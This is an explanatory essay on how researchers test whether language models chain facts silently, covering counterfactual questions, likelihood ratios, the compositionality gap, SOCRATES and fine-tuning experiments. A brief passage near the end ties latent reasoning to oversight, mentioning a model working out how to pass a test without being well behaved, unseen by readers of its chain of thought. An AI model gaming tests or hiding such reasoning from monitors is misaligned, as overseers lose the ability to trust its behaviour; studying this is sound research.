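# Counterfactual and chained questions as tests of hidden reasoning in language models

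## What a question can show about hidden reasoning

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the text so far, it assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. ChatGPT and its competitors are language models trained further for conversation.

A language model often answers a question correctly at once, even when a person would need a moment to work through a step or two. The model may have worked through those steps internally, or it may have produced the word that most often appears with the words in the question. The correct answer looks the same either way, so researchers have written questions for which the two methods lead to different answers.

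### Where the answers come from

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains how a model acquires factual knowledge in training. The model predicts the next token of an existing text, and a measure called loss records how far the prediction was from the actual token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the weights contain a great deal of factual information, because facts help with prediction. For example, giving "France" a high probability after "Paris is the capital of" lowers the loss. This information is the model's stored knowledge, as opposed to facts that a user supplies in the prompt.

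The loss depends only on the model's guess. A model that remembers a pairing of words gets the same score as one that works through two intermediate steps to the same token, so we cannot tell from the training method alone which of these a given model does.

For each new token, the model makes one pass through its layers, a fixed series of calculations. The number of layers is the same for hard and easy questions. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which are called its chain of thought. If it first writes down a birth year, for example, every later pass can use that year. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes improvements increasingly to further training after the initial phase and to extra computation at the time of use.

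Hidden, or latent, reasoning is inference that a model carries out in its internal activity, with no intermediate step in its output. The usual way to test for it is a no-CoT condition ("CoT" for chain of thought), in which the model must answer immediately. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that many models write out their working even when told to give only the final answer. They therefore distinguish a requested direct answer from a forced one, for which the experimenter writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off a few words later. A no-CoT score means little unless one knows what stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. Preventing a model from reasoning in writing is also getting harder, since the flagship models of three leading developers no longer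 accept a request with reasoning switched off.

### Inference and association

In these tests, a model counts as inferring an answer when the answer depends on an intermediate result that the model has computed, meaning that a different result would have led to a different answer. The result's presence somewhere in the model's activity is not enough. This definition is operational and leaves open whether the model understands anything.

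Association is an older idea, from philosophy and psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes it as a link by which one idea brings up another without intermediate computations, as "salt" brings up "pepper". In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of the link reflects how often the two have occurred together. A language model answers by association when it produces an answer because that answer often occurs with words in the question, without deriving it.

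A shortcut is any way of reaching the correct answer that skips the inference the question was meant to require. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes shortcuts as correlations or superficial rules of thumb that mimic reasoning without the underlying computation. Association causes most of the problems, but lucky guesses and complete answers memorised from the training text are also shortcuts.

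These questions don't draw a sharp line between retrieving knowledge and reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by how much a model must transform information to reach the answer, and treats the difference as a continuum, with most tasks requiring some of each. Looking up one fact and using it to look up another is a modest kind of inference, towards the low end of that continuum, since it involves no calculation or weighing of evidence.

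Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys the usual definitions of reasoning, which come down to thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that language models do not meet them. On this view, training rewards matching the statistics of text and does not enforce logical consistency, so what looks like logic is a regularity the model has learned from its data. Højer prefers the term "inference" in the statistical sense, which roughly means prediction. But everything a language model produces is inference in that sense, so the term cannot distinguish one route to an answer from another. *Language and Thought* (2025) similarly treats next-token prediction as a very basic model of all inference in language, but concedes that nobody would naturally call merely continuing a sentence an inference. The operational definition is narrower and counts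 a continuation only if the model reached it through an intermediate result.

Gottlieb and colleagues go further than Højer and argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They test for association by asking how a transition from one thought to another can be changed. Someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk will still feel queasy at the smell, even after learning that poison was to blame. Argument does not weaken the association, but repeatedly meeting the smell without getting sick does, as does pairing the smell with something of the opposite value. They argue that further training of a language model works in just these two ways, and that chatting with a model does not amount to rational persuasion either.

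Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, their test concerns how a link can be broken, not whether an answer passed through an intermediate result. A model might get from a singer to a birth year by one association, and from the year to an Olympic host by another. They could fairly call the whole sequence associative, but it would still be inference in the operational sense, because a different year would have led to a different host. They also report the view of the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who rejects a sharp divide between association and inference and regards inference as a rarefied form of association. An experimenter can find out whether the answer depended on the year without settling that dispute.

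### One question with two names

A chained question requires looking up one fact and then using it to look up another. Each lookup is a hop. For example, SOCRATES, a dataset of such questions, includes the unfinished sentence "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the ...", which the model must complete. The first hop leads from Johansson to 1984, and the second from 1984 to Los Angeles and so to the United States. The intermediate answer that links the two hops is called the bridge. Here it is 1984, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

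A model that completes the sentence with "United States" is right, but its answer is almost no evidence that it reasoned through Johansson's birth year. Johansson is American, and the United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country. A model that had never learned her birth year could give the same answer just by associating the United States with the Olympics and with Johansson.

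If the name is replaced with Miley Cyrus and nothing else changes, the correct answer becomes Spain, because Cyrus was born in 1992 and the Games that year were in Barcelona. The associations hardly change. Cyrus is also a famous American, so they still favour the United States. That was the correct answer before, but it is now a lure, a wrong answer that association makes attractive. A model that takes the hops should now give a different answer from one that follows the associations.

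Only the Cyrus version tests for hidden reasoning, but it is no harder than the other version for a person with an almanac. Both versions have the same format and require the same kind of lookup.

"Spain" would not be proof, however, because the training text may contain a sentence that mentions Cyrus together with the Barcelona Games, and the model could have stored that connection whole. A question can also have fewer hops than it seems to. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example of a question about the birthday of the 17th US president. Writers introduce presidents by number so often that "17th US president" is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so the question is closer to one hop than two.

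### The likelihood ratio

How much a correct answer shows can be put as a number, at least in principle:

likelihood ratio = P(correct answer | inference) ÷ P(correct answer | association)

The numerator is the chance of a correct answer from a model that can chain such lookups silently. The denominator is the chance of the same answer from a model that only associates. Doctors use the same kind of ratio to judge diagnostic tests. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains that, in medicine, the ratio is how many times more likely a given test result is in people who have the disease than in people who do not.

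In an invented example, a model capable of inference gets either version right 90% of the time, while pure association gets the Johansson version right 60% of the time and the Cyrus version only 5%. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for Johansson and 0.9/0.05 = 18 for Cyrus. On the rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 1 and 2 is minimal evidence, and one above 10 is large and often conclusive.

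Multiplying the ratio by the initial odds of inference gives the odds after seeing the answer. Someone who started at even odds should be 60% confident in inference after a correct answer about Johansson, and about 95% confident after a correct answer about Cyrus.

The numerator is the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from the denominator. Making a question harder therefore doesn't help by itself. If we replace Cyrus with an actress so obscure that even a capable model is right only 10% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.1/0.05 = 2. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) states the general principle that a result from an experiment on reasoning decides between rival hypotheses only where they predict different outcomes.

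Ratios from several questions can be multiplied only if the questions do not share a shortcut. If two questions use celebrities born in 1992, the answer to both is Spain, and a model that happened to lean towards Spain would get both right. The singer Adele would be a better second choice because she was born in 1988, which makes the answer South Korea, while a model relying on association would presumably answer the United Kingdom.

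The number on the bottom line is the hard one to determine, because nobody knows in advance everything a model has learned about a singer and a sporting event. Researchers have tried to lower it in several ways. Some write chained questions about well-known facts, facts they have newly taught a model, or facts joined by a number. Others ask counterfactual questions about what would follow if something false were true, set familiar tasks under altered rules, or ask which of several causes would *not* have produced a result.

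### Why a failure shows less than a success

If the model answers "United States" to the Cyrus question, that is weaker evidence against inference than the invented numbers above imply. On those numbers, a wrong answer has a 10% chance given inference and a 95% chance given association, a ratio of about 0.1, so someone who started at even odds should end up less than 10% confident in inference. But the 90% on the top line was chosen on the assumption that nothing else could go wrong, and several things can.

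The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is a missing fact. If the weights do not hold Cyrus's birth year, the model cannot compute the bridge, however good it is at chaining lookups.

The format of a question can also mask a model's ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, take the idea of a task demand from child psychology, where a child may fail a test because they don't understand what the experimenter is asking. They contrast two ways of measuring how well a model predicts a word. One is to ask the model a question ("What word is most likely to come next in the following text?"), and the other is to give it the text and read off the probability it assigns to the word. Asking the question requires the model to interpret an instruction as well as predict the word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same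 point about models without conversational training, which may be unable to reply in the required form even when they assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

Limited computation can also explain a failure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a model that must answer at once to a student who fails a mental arithmetic problem but solves it immediately with pen and paper. They conclude that the failure does not show a lack of competence. That is right about general competence, but a test of latent reasoning is meant to measure what the model can do without writing. A model that can chain the two lookups only in writing has failed to chain them silently, but it would be wrong to conclude that it cannot chain them at all.

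Millière and Rathkopf describe a further possibility, in which a model has a working mechanism for a problem but another process interferes with it. This complicates the whole approach. The Cyrus question can distinguish reasoning from association because association so strongly favours the United States, but the same association could override a correct computation. A model might reach 1992 and still give the wrong country. A stronger association makes a correct answer better evidence of reasoning, but it also makes this kind of failure more likely.

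In the invented example, doubts about facts and format might lower the chance of a correct answer given inference from 90% to 40%. A success would still have a ratio of 0.4/0.05 = 8, which raises someone's confidence in inference from 50% to 89%. A failure would have a ratio of 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers that confidence only from 50% to 39%. The doubts therefore barely weaken a success as evidence for inference, but they remove most of the weight of a failure as evidence against it.

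An experimenter can rule out some explanations for a model's failure on the full question. Asking separately for Cyrus's birth year and the host of the 1992 Games, in the same format, will show whether the model knows both facts and can express them. Letting it answer the full question with a chain of thought will show whether it can combine them in writing. If it passes all of these checks but still fails when it must answer immediately, a missing fact and the odd format are no longer good explanations for the failure.

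## Chained questions about well-known facts

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues turned the check of asking for each fact separately into a measurement. Their paper, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, defined the compositionality gap as the share of chained questions that a model gets wrong even though it gets both component questions right:

compositionality gap = (both component answers right, chained answer wrong) ÷ (both component answers right)

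Suppose a model is asked 100 chained questions and can correctly state both facts needed for 50 of them. If it gets 20 of those 50 wrong, its gap is 40%. The other 50 questions don't count because the model is missing at least one of the facts it would have to combine.

### The gap and the size of the model

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's models from before ChatGPT, on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. One of their datasets is Compositional Celebrities. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses 6,547 of its questions. They fall into 14 types, all about an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, and the bridge in each question is one of 117 countries.

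Chained questions about well-known facts vary a lot in how much evidence of hidden reasoning they provide. The singer Björk was born in Reykjavik, so any short biography of her puts the answer to "What is the capital of the country where Björk was born?" next to her name. A question about that country's international calling code is a better test because the answer, +354, rarely appears near her name, and a model that gives it has probably first identified the country as Iceland. An average score over both types of question mixes strong evidence with weak.

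The gap did not close as the models grew, even at 175 billion parameters (weights), the size of the largest GPT-3 model, as Karmim, Martí and colleagues note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). Larger models could still be better at combining facts, because each model's gap is measured only on questions for which it gets both facts right. A small model may do so only for the most famous celebrities, so its gap covers only the easiest questions. A large model also gets the birthplaces of minor celebrities right, so its gap covers harder questions too. It could beat the small model on every question they share and still have the same gap. A fairer comparison would use only the shared questions.

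Later models do somewhat better. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. Two chain facts (from a park to its country's capital, and from a book to its author's birth year), one is arithmetic, and one requires finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. The gap falls from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in Meta's Llama 3 family, and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in OLMo 2, another family of open models. Each increase in size helps less than the one before, and the gap does not shrink between the 70-billion Llama model and the 405-billion version trained to follow instructions.

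A similar gap appears in longer chains. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) assembled 967 four-hop multiple-choice questions and also asked each component question separately. Even when models had answered all four components correctly, they chose the right answer to the full question only about 60% of the time when answering directly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Reasoning in writing raised accuracy by almost 22 percentage points.

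The answer options can also make some hops unnecessary. One *Omanic* question requires naming a political party from the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida*. The party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, and that number is how many different three-person committees can be formed from seven candidates. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland and the number is 35, so the party is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. But the options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, and anyone who recognises these as Irish parties doesn't need to identify the author.

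Shortcuts like this and real chaining both shrink the compositionality gap. A model that had memorised the answer to every chained question would have no gap. The gap is a reasonable measure of how often models fail to combine facts they know, but subtracting it from 100% gives a poor measure of how often they succeed by inference. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, think that memorised answers to two-hop questions could largely, though not fully, explain the scores models get without a chain of thought.

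### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

The question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics comes from SOCRATES, a dataset that Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They tried to remove the shortcuts in several steps before computing a score.

The researchers started with the choice of relations. Some pairs of relations link a first entity and an answer that often appear together in ordinary text. For example, if a question goes from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year, an article about the director will usually contain both the film's title and the year. Other pairs link things that people have little reason to mention together, such as an actress and the country that hosted the Olympics in the year she was born.

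Yang and colleagues then excluded individual questions whose first entity and answer, such as "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States", might have appeared together in training. Developers of commercial models do not publish their training text, so Yang and colleagues searched open collections of text as a proxy and excluded a question if both names appeared in the same document. This rule is cautious because it applies even if the document doesn't mention the Olympics or anyone's birth, since a possible direct link between the names is enough to exclude the question.

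The remaining step was to remove questions that a model could guess. Some answers are easy to guess because they are common, like the United States for Olympic hosts. One way to catch such a question is to delete the name and check whether the model still answers correctly. Other answers are partly visible in the question, as in some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's own tasks, which they did not build to exclude shortcuts. One goes from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to its maker and then to the city where the maker has its headquarters, which is also called Toyota. A model could get this right by repeating the first word of the question. Another goes from Mount Rainier National Park to the United States and then to Washington, D.C. The park is in the state of Washington, so a model that merely associates the mountain with the word "Washington" could produce most of the answer.

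All these steps are meant to lower the denominator of the likelihood ratio, but they may also lower the numerator if the remaining questions are about people the model has learned less about.

### Latent composability

Yang and colleagues score the questions that remain by their latent composability. This is the share of chained questions that a model answers correctly without a chain of thought, out of those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly:

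latent composability = (both single hops right and chained answer right) ÷ (both single hops right)

On a given set of questions it is the compositionality gap subtracted from 100%. Here are some invented results for one model on 100 questions:

| What the model knows | Questions | Chained answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 40 | 10 |
| Only one of the facts | 45 | 5 |
| Neither fact | 15 | 1 |
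| Total | 100 | 16 |

The model gets 16% of all the questions right, but this number depends on both its knowledge and its ability to chain facts. Its latent composability is 10/40, or 25%, and its compositionality gap is 75%.

A model that knows both hops may still reach the right answer through a shortcut, and the other rows of the table give a rough idea of how common shortcuts are. If the single-hop questions measured the model's knowledge correctly, the 6 right answers out of 60 in those rows must come from guesses or shortcuts, a rate of 10%.

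If shortcuts work equally often when the model knows both facts, we can correct for them. Let c be the chance that chaining succeeds, and suppose that chaining and shortcuts succeed or fail independently. The model then gets a question wrong only if both fail, so 0.75 = (1 − c) × 0.9, and c is about 17% rather than 25%. The true correction is probably larger, because a model tends to know both facts when its training text often mentions the people and places concerned, and that text also contains most of the shortcuts.

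### Countries and years

The results depend heavily on the kind of bridge. The best models reach a latent composability of about 80% when the bridge is a country, but only about 5% when it is a year, as in the Johansson question. The scores vary far less between kinds of bridge when models write out their reasoning, so the models can evidently use a birth year once they have written it down.

The tested models date from 2024, and scores have since risen. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers 60% of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* under the best conditions, compared with 9.7% for the older GPT-4. In many of those questions, the unstated intermediate answer is a number used to identify a year, so the 5% score was not a permanent limit on language models. It still needs explaining, because the 2024 models did much better with countries.

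Recent open models can chain facts silently when the facts are in the prompt, so a general inability to chain doesn't explain their failures on well-known facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of facts in the prompt, with invented names so that stored knowledge couldn't help, and sixteen decoy chains mixed in. With reasoning switched off, all the reported models followed the two-hop chains 100% of the time. When they had to recall real facts from their weights, they got only 37% to 64% right, although they had answered each single-fact question correctly. The models seem to have trouble retrieving two facts from their weights, one after the other, in a single pass.

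The order in which a model stores its facts could cause such trouble. The layers run in a fixed sequence, so a model that works out the year in a late layer cannot use it for a lookup that happens in an early one. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order about half the time. That would give a score of about 50%, or more if the model stores some facts in several places. A random order therefore cannot explain a score as low as 5%. The order would have to be systematically wrong when the intermediate fact is a year, for instance because a model retrieves a person's birth year much later than their country.

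Some evidence supports the idea that the first lookup is the problem. Yang and colleagues found internal traces of the bridge more often in the kinds of question with higher latent composability. Perhaps a celebrity's country is so central to most text about them that a model retrieves it as soon as it reads the name, but retrieves the birth year only when someone asks for it. The single-hop check would not reveal this difference, because a model answering "When was Cyrus born?" can use all of its layers to find the year. In the chained question, it must find the year early enough to leave layers for the second lookup.

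Another explanation is that the second lookup fails. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts made of symbols. The training data included each fact on its own, but two-hop combinations of only some facts. The researchers tested the model on combinations that were not in the training data. If the second fact had appeared in another combination, the model eventually learned to answer, with perfect accuracy if the first fact had also appeared in one and partial accuracy if it had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the model trained. The lower layers still computed the bridge correctly, but the upper layers had not learned to use it to look up the second fact.

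For SOCRATES, this would mean that models get practice in using an unnamed country but not an unnamed year. This is plausible because writers often say that someone returned to their native country and settled in its capital, and predicting the capital's name in such a sentence requires the same step as answering a country question. It is hard to think of a common sentence that requires working out the Olympic host in a person's birth year. But nobody can confirm this explanation for a commercial model without its training text.

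Results from Karmim and colleagues give less support for calling the country score inference. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university. The models answered about 97% of single questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. When the training text also included two-hop sentences about some of these people, accuracy on two-hop questions rose to as much as 76% for people in that group but stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

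If large models worked this way, a high score on questions about countries would mostly reflect how often the training text had already combined the facts. I doubt the finding fully applies to large models. The largest model in that study had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Gemini 3 Pro's 60% score also covers questions that pair a chemical element's atomic number with the year of a Nobel Prize, a combination that hardly any text contains.

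### Could the country score still reflect a shortcut?

Simple guessing can't explain a score of 80%. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 80% only if that answer were correct for 80% of the questions, and Yang and colleagues removed guessable questions.

Missed co-occurrences are a more serious worry, but the year questions provide a rough check. If the filter had let many memorised answers through, some should have appeared among the year questions too. The score on those questions is only 5%, including any correct answers reached by real chaining. A similar rate of leakage among the country questions would account for about 5 of the 80 percentage points.

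The argument depends on countries and years leaking equally, and they probably do not. A person's country affects almost everything written about them, including the names of their relatives, the towns they lived in and the language of the quotations. The same words appear in texts about the country's capital, currency and food. A model could therefore get from a Norwegian-sounding name to a Norwegian-sounding answer even if no document contained both and it never identified the country as Norway. A search for the two names in the same document can't detect this kind of link. A person's birth year affects the surrounding text much less. Texts about someone born in 1992 don't contain more Spanish words because Barcelona hosted the Olympics that year. Part of the difference between 80% and 5% may exist because the filter removed nearly all the shortcuts for years but left some vague ones for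 countries.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence that models sometimes jump straight to the answer. One Llama model correctly gave the birth years of films' directors with no detectable trace of the directors themselves. Such jumps were most common in tasks where applying one fixed shift to the numbers that represent a question's words moves them towards those that represent its answer. They did not filter their tasks, so ordinary co-occurrence may explain the film result. But a region's vocabulary might give questions about countries a similar structure.

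If vague regional cues alone gave the right answer to half of the country questions, chaining would still have to succeed on 60% of all the country questions to bring the total to 80%, by the same formula as for the invented table (1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8). Without any chaining, the cues would have to give the exact answer 80% of the time, which seems unlikely because they point to a region and not to a particular capital or calling code. The 2024 models therefore probably did chain facts through countries, but less than 80% of the time.

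Questions about people born outside the country they are associated with would be a better test of whether a model relies on regional cues. The actor Bruce Willis, for example, is associated with the United States but was born in West Germany. The calling code of his country of birth is +49, but the regional cues all suggest +1. A model that knows the birthplaces and scores as well on such questions as on ordinary ones is very unlikely to be relying on those cues.

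### The limits of filtering

All filtering by co-occurrence depends on knowing what text a model was trained on, and nobody outside the company knows this for a commercial model. Karmim and colleagues say that the cause of a failure to combine facts can't be diagnosed in such models because their developers don't disclose the training data. The cause of a success can't be diagnosed either, for the same reason. Searching an open collection of text can show that a link exists somewhere on the web, but finding nothing doesn't show that the link was absent from books, licensed archives or machine-written text that a company added.

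Searching the right text is still difficult. A document may refer to Miley Cyrus as "the singer" or to Spain as "the host nation", or it may be in Japanese. A search for the two English names would miss such documents. Balesni and colleagues consider filtering at the scale of a training corpus so difficult that they draw no strong conclusions about the role of memorisation.

Some researchers filter by a database instead, which is easier but weaker. Detkov and colleagues build their questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and drop a chain if Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or if a later entity appears in the name of an earlier one. One of their examples is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Wikidata may have no direct link from the film to 1946, the year of Steven Spielberg's birth, but many articles about Spielberg mention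 both. Association could therefore account for a good deal of the 37% to 64% that their models score without the facts in the prompt, so it is unsurprising that these figures are far above SOCRATES's 5% for years.

A stricter filter, which rejects a question if any document mentions both its subject and its answer, has the opposite problem of removing good questions, because it ignores whether the document gives away the answer. The Cyrus question is a good test, but Cyrus is so famous that some document is bound to mention both her and Spain, if only in a list of concert dates. The filter would reject the question because of that list, even though the list doesn't suggest that Spain hosted the 1992 Olympics.

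The remaining questions probably involve lesser-known people and unusual answers, because famous names appear in the same documents as almost any answer. Latent composability counts only those questions for which the model knows both facts, so the final set also differs between models. A score on this set could underestimate how well a model chains facts about famous people, whose details it may retrieve sooner and more reliably. The score is also weak evidence of how often a model chains facts in ordinary use, where the training text already contains the answers to many of the questions people ask, so the model doesn't need to chain facts to answer them.

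## Chained questions about facts taught to the model in training

Researchers can invent two facts, teach them to a finished model by fine-tuning, and then ask a question that joins them. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on a small set of texts, which here the researchers write themselves. They therefore know exactly which names appear together in those texts and don't need to search the original training text.

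The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). In one example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The names are odd because the researchers chose words that Llama 3, one of their models, reads as single tokens. The chained question asks where Russ's spouse was born. Nothing written before the experiment connects this Russ with a city called Showing, so a model that relies on earlier associations can only pick a city at random. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is therefore the chance of a lucky guess, whereas for questions about real people it has to be estimated.

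### Two invented facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 groups of three names like Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 groups, the training text contained the two single facts and the chained question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. These examples encouraged the models to learn a general method of combining facts. For the other 243 groups, the training text contained only the two single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the chained question for the test. They wrote every question in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact rather than one sentence. This made 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

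Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The models learned the individual facts and did well on new chained questions when they could write out a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

A model can make partial progress that doesn't show up in its accuracy. Suppose there are 200 possible cities, and a model with no idea of the answer gives each a probability of 0.5%. If some weak inference doubled the right city's probability to 1%, the model would still almost never name it, so its accuracy would stay near zero. But its loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer) would fall from about 5.3 to 4.6. Balesni and colleagues therefore compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. For Llama and Qwen, whose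 loss they could compute, the two stayed almost equal throughout training, which means these models did not favour the right city even slightly.

The models knew both facts, could state them in the right format and could combine them in writing, which rules out the usual explanations for their failure. The first version of the paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts silently. It named the failure after the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer questions that go from B to A. It also noted a possible benefit for AI safety, since a model that can't combine facts silently would have to plan in writing, where people could read it.

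### Two invented facts seen together

When Balesni and colleagues put the fact about Russ and the fact about Hay in the same training document and changed nothing else, Llama now answered some of the test questions directly. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed in with those about ten other couples.

The model's success when facts share a document is weak evidence of chaining. As the researchers note, a document that mentions Russ and then Showing makes one name predictive of the other, so the model may answer without using Hay. SOCRATES avoids this shortcut by leaving out pairs of names that appear in the same document.

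They also separated the two facts with other text. Remarks about how tall Russ and Hay are and how often they go climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy but left it above chance. With ten other couples, the accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

None of this rules out association. If a model had only linked Russ to every city in his document, and the document mentioned three other couples, the model would have four cities to choose from and would be right a quarter of the time. With ten other couples, it would be right about 9% of the time, and its loss would still be lower than the loss for shuffled answers, which mostly come from other documents. The wrong cities in the same document would make a better baseline. A model that names Showing much more often than the other cities in Russ's document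 must have learned something about who is married to whom, or at least about which city goes with which person.

The model's success when the facts are in the prompt is harder to dismiss, because it had never seen these facts before and had to work out which city belonged to Russ. A guess among the eleven cities would be right only 9% of the time. But this success is only weak evidence that the model can chain stored knowledge, because it can look back at both facts in the prompt instead of retrieving them from its weights.

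### One invented fact and one real one

A later version of the paper added an experiment in which only the first fact is invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers could then ask who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language, or what year it was released.

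They built 17 such datasets of around 20 invented facts each and fine-tuned the model separately on each one. The training text contained no chained questions. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the chained questions correctly, and its loss was well below the loss for shuffled answers. If none of the correct answers were lucky guesses, the model combined the facts in about 0.20/0.65, or 31%, of the cases where it recalled both.

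The shuffled answers control for guessing. A model that knows only that the question concerns a programming language could guess a plausible decade for the release year and sometimes be right. This kind of guess would do equally well on the shuffled answers, because they are also release years of programming languages. The loss can be lower on the correct answers than on the shuffled ones only if the model knows which language belongs to which person.

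However, the names might help a model guess some of the answers. The paper's example of a country of birth is Finland, and its example of a person is again Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname, so a model could perhaps guess that she was born in Finland, and then that her country's capital is Helsinki, without having learned the invented fact. Asking the model the same questions before fine-tuning would show whether it can guess this way. Such guesses are unlikely to explain the whole result, because nothing about the name suggests Scala.

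### Spurious failures

This experiment overturned the general conclusion of the first version by showing that the Llama model that had scored at chance with two invented facts could combine facts silently. The researchers changed the title to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and warned that artificial experiments can produce spurious failures as well as spurious successes. In a spurious failure, the model has the ability being tested but fails because of how the experimenters set up the test.

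A model that can chain some facts failed the original test as completely as a model that can chain none would have. The likelihood ratio for a failure was therefore close to 1, so the failure was almost no evidence about the general ability to chain facts, despite the four models, 243 test questions and careful analysis of the loss. It was still good evidence on the narrower question of whether models can silently combine two facts learned by fine-tuning on separate documents.

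Chance performance also makes the spurious failure hard to spot, because complete failure looks more like a fundamental limit. If the models had been right 5% of the time, someone might have looked for the conditions under which they succeeded.

The later version draws a similar lesson for safety. Trivia about invented couples is different from the reasoning people most want to monitor, such as a model working out how to pass a test without being well behaved. The facts needed for that reasoning may already be in the prompt or be very prominent in the weights, so a model's inability to combine facts about Russ and Hay offers little reassurance.

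### Why the facts don't combine

Balesni and colleagues first suspected that the models stored the two facts in the wrong order, with the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama in stages, changing only selected layers in each stage to force the two kinds of fact into the right order. The loss on the chained questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The staged training also damaged the model's memory of the single facts, so the test was imperfect. Still, if order had been the main problem, fixing it should have helped much more.

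They also rewarded the model during training for representing Hay internally while it processed the question about Russ. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

Their remaining suggestion is that the bridge has a different role in each fact. Hay is the output in the fact about Russ, so fine-tuning only has to make the model produce that word. In the fact about Hay, the name is the input to another lookup. The numbers inside the model that lead it to write "Hay" may be quite different from those it needs to look up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves the problem because the name then becomes an input.

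Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, changed facts about entities that the models already knew, then asked chained questions that depended on the new facts. For example, after learning that someone was now a citizen of Japan, a model had to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered about 30% of 213 chained questions correctly. Before the change, they had answered 51% to 54% of the original versions correctly.

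Shi then recorded the numbers that represent "Japan" when the original model reads a plain sentence about Japan, and inserted them into the middle layers of the fine-tuned model where it processes "the country of citizenship" of the person. In Qwen 2.5, this raised accuracy on questions phrased as unfinished sentences from 21–28% (depending on the fine-tuning method) to about 54%. Inserting the numbers for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The second lookup evidently still worked, but ordinary fine-tuning had not supplied the bridge in a form that lookup could use.

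An extra term in the fine-tuning loss can supply that form by pushing the model's representation of the phrase towards its representation of the new entity. Shi tried this on the test that pairs invented people with real entities, and Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. The most one could expect was 67%, the score when the question names the real entity. The training text still contained no chained questions. The extra term does part of the first hop, so the 49% doesn't measure how well models chain facts learned in the ordinary way. But the improvement shows that the teaching method caused much of the original failure.

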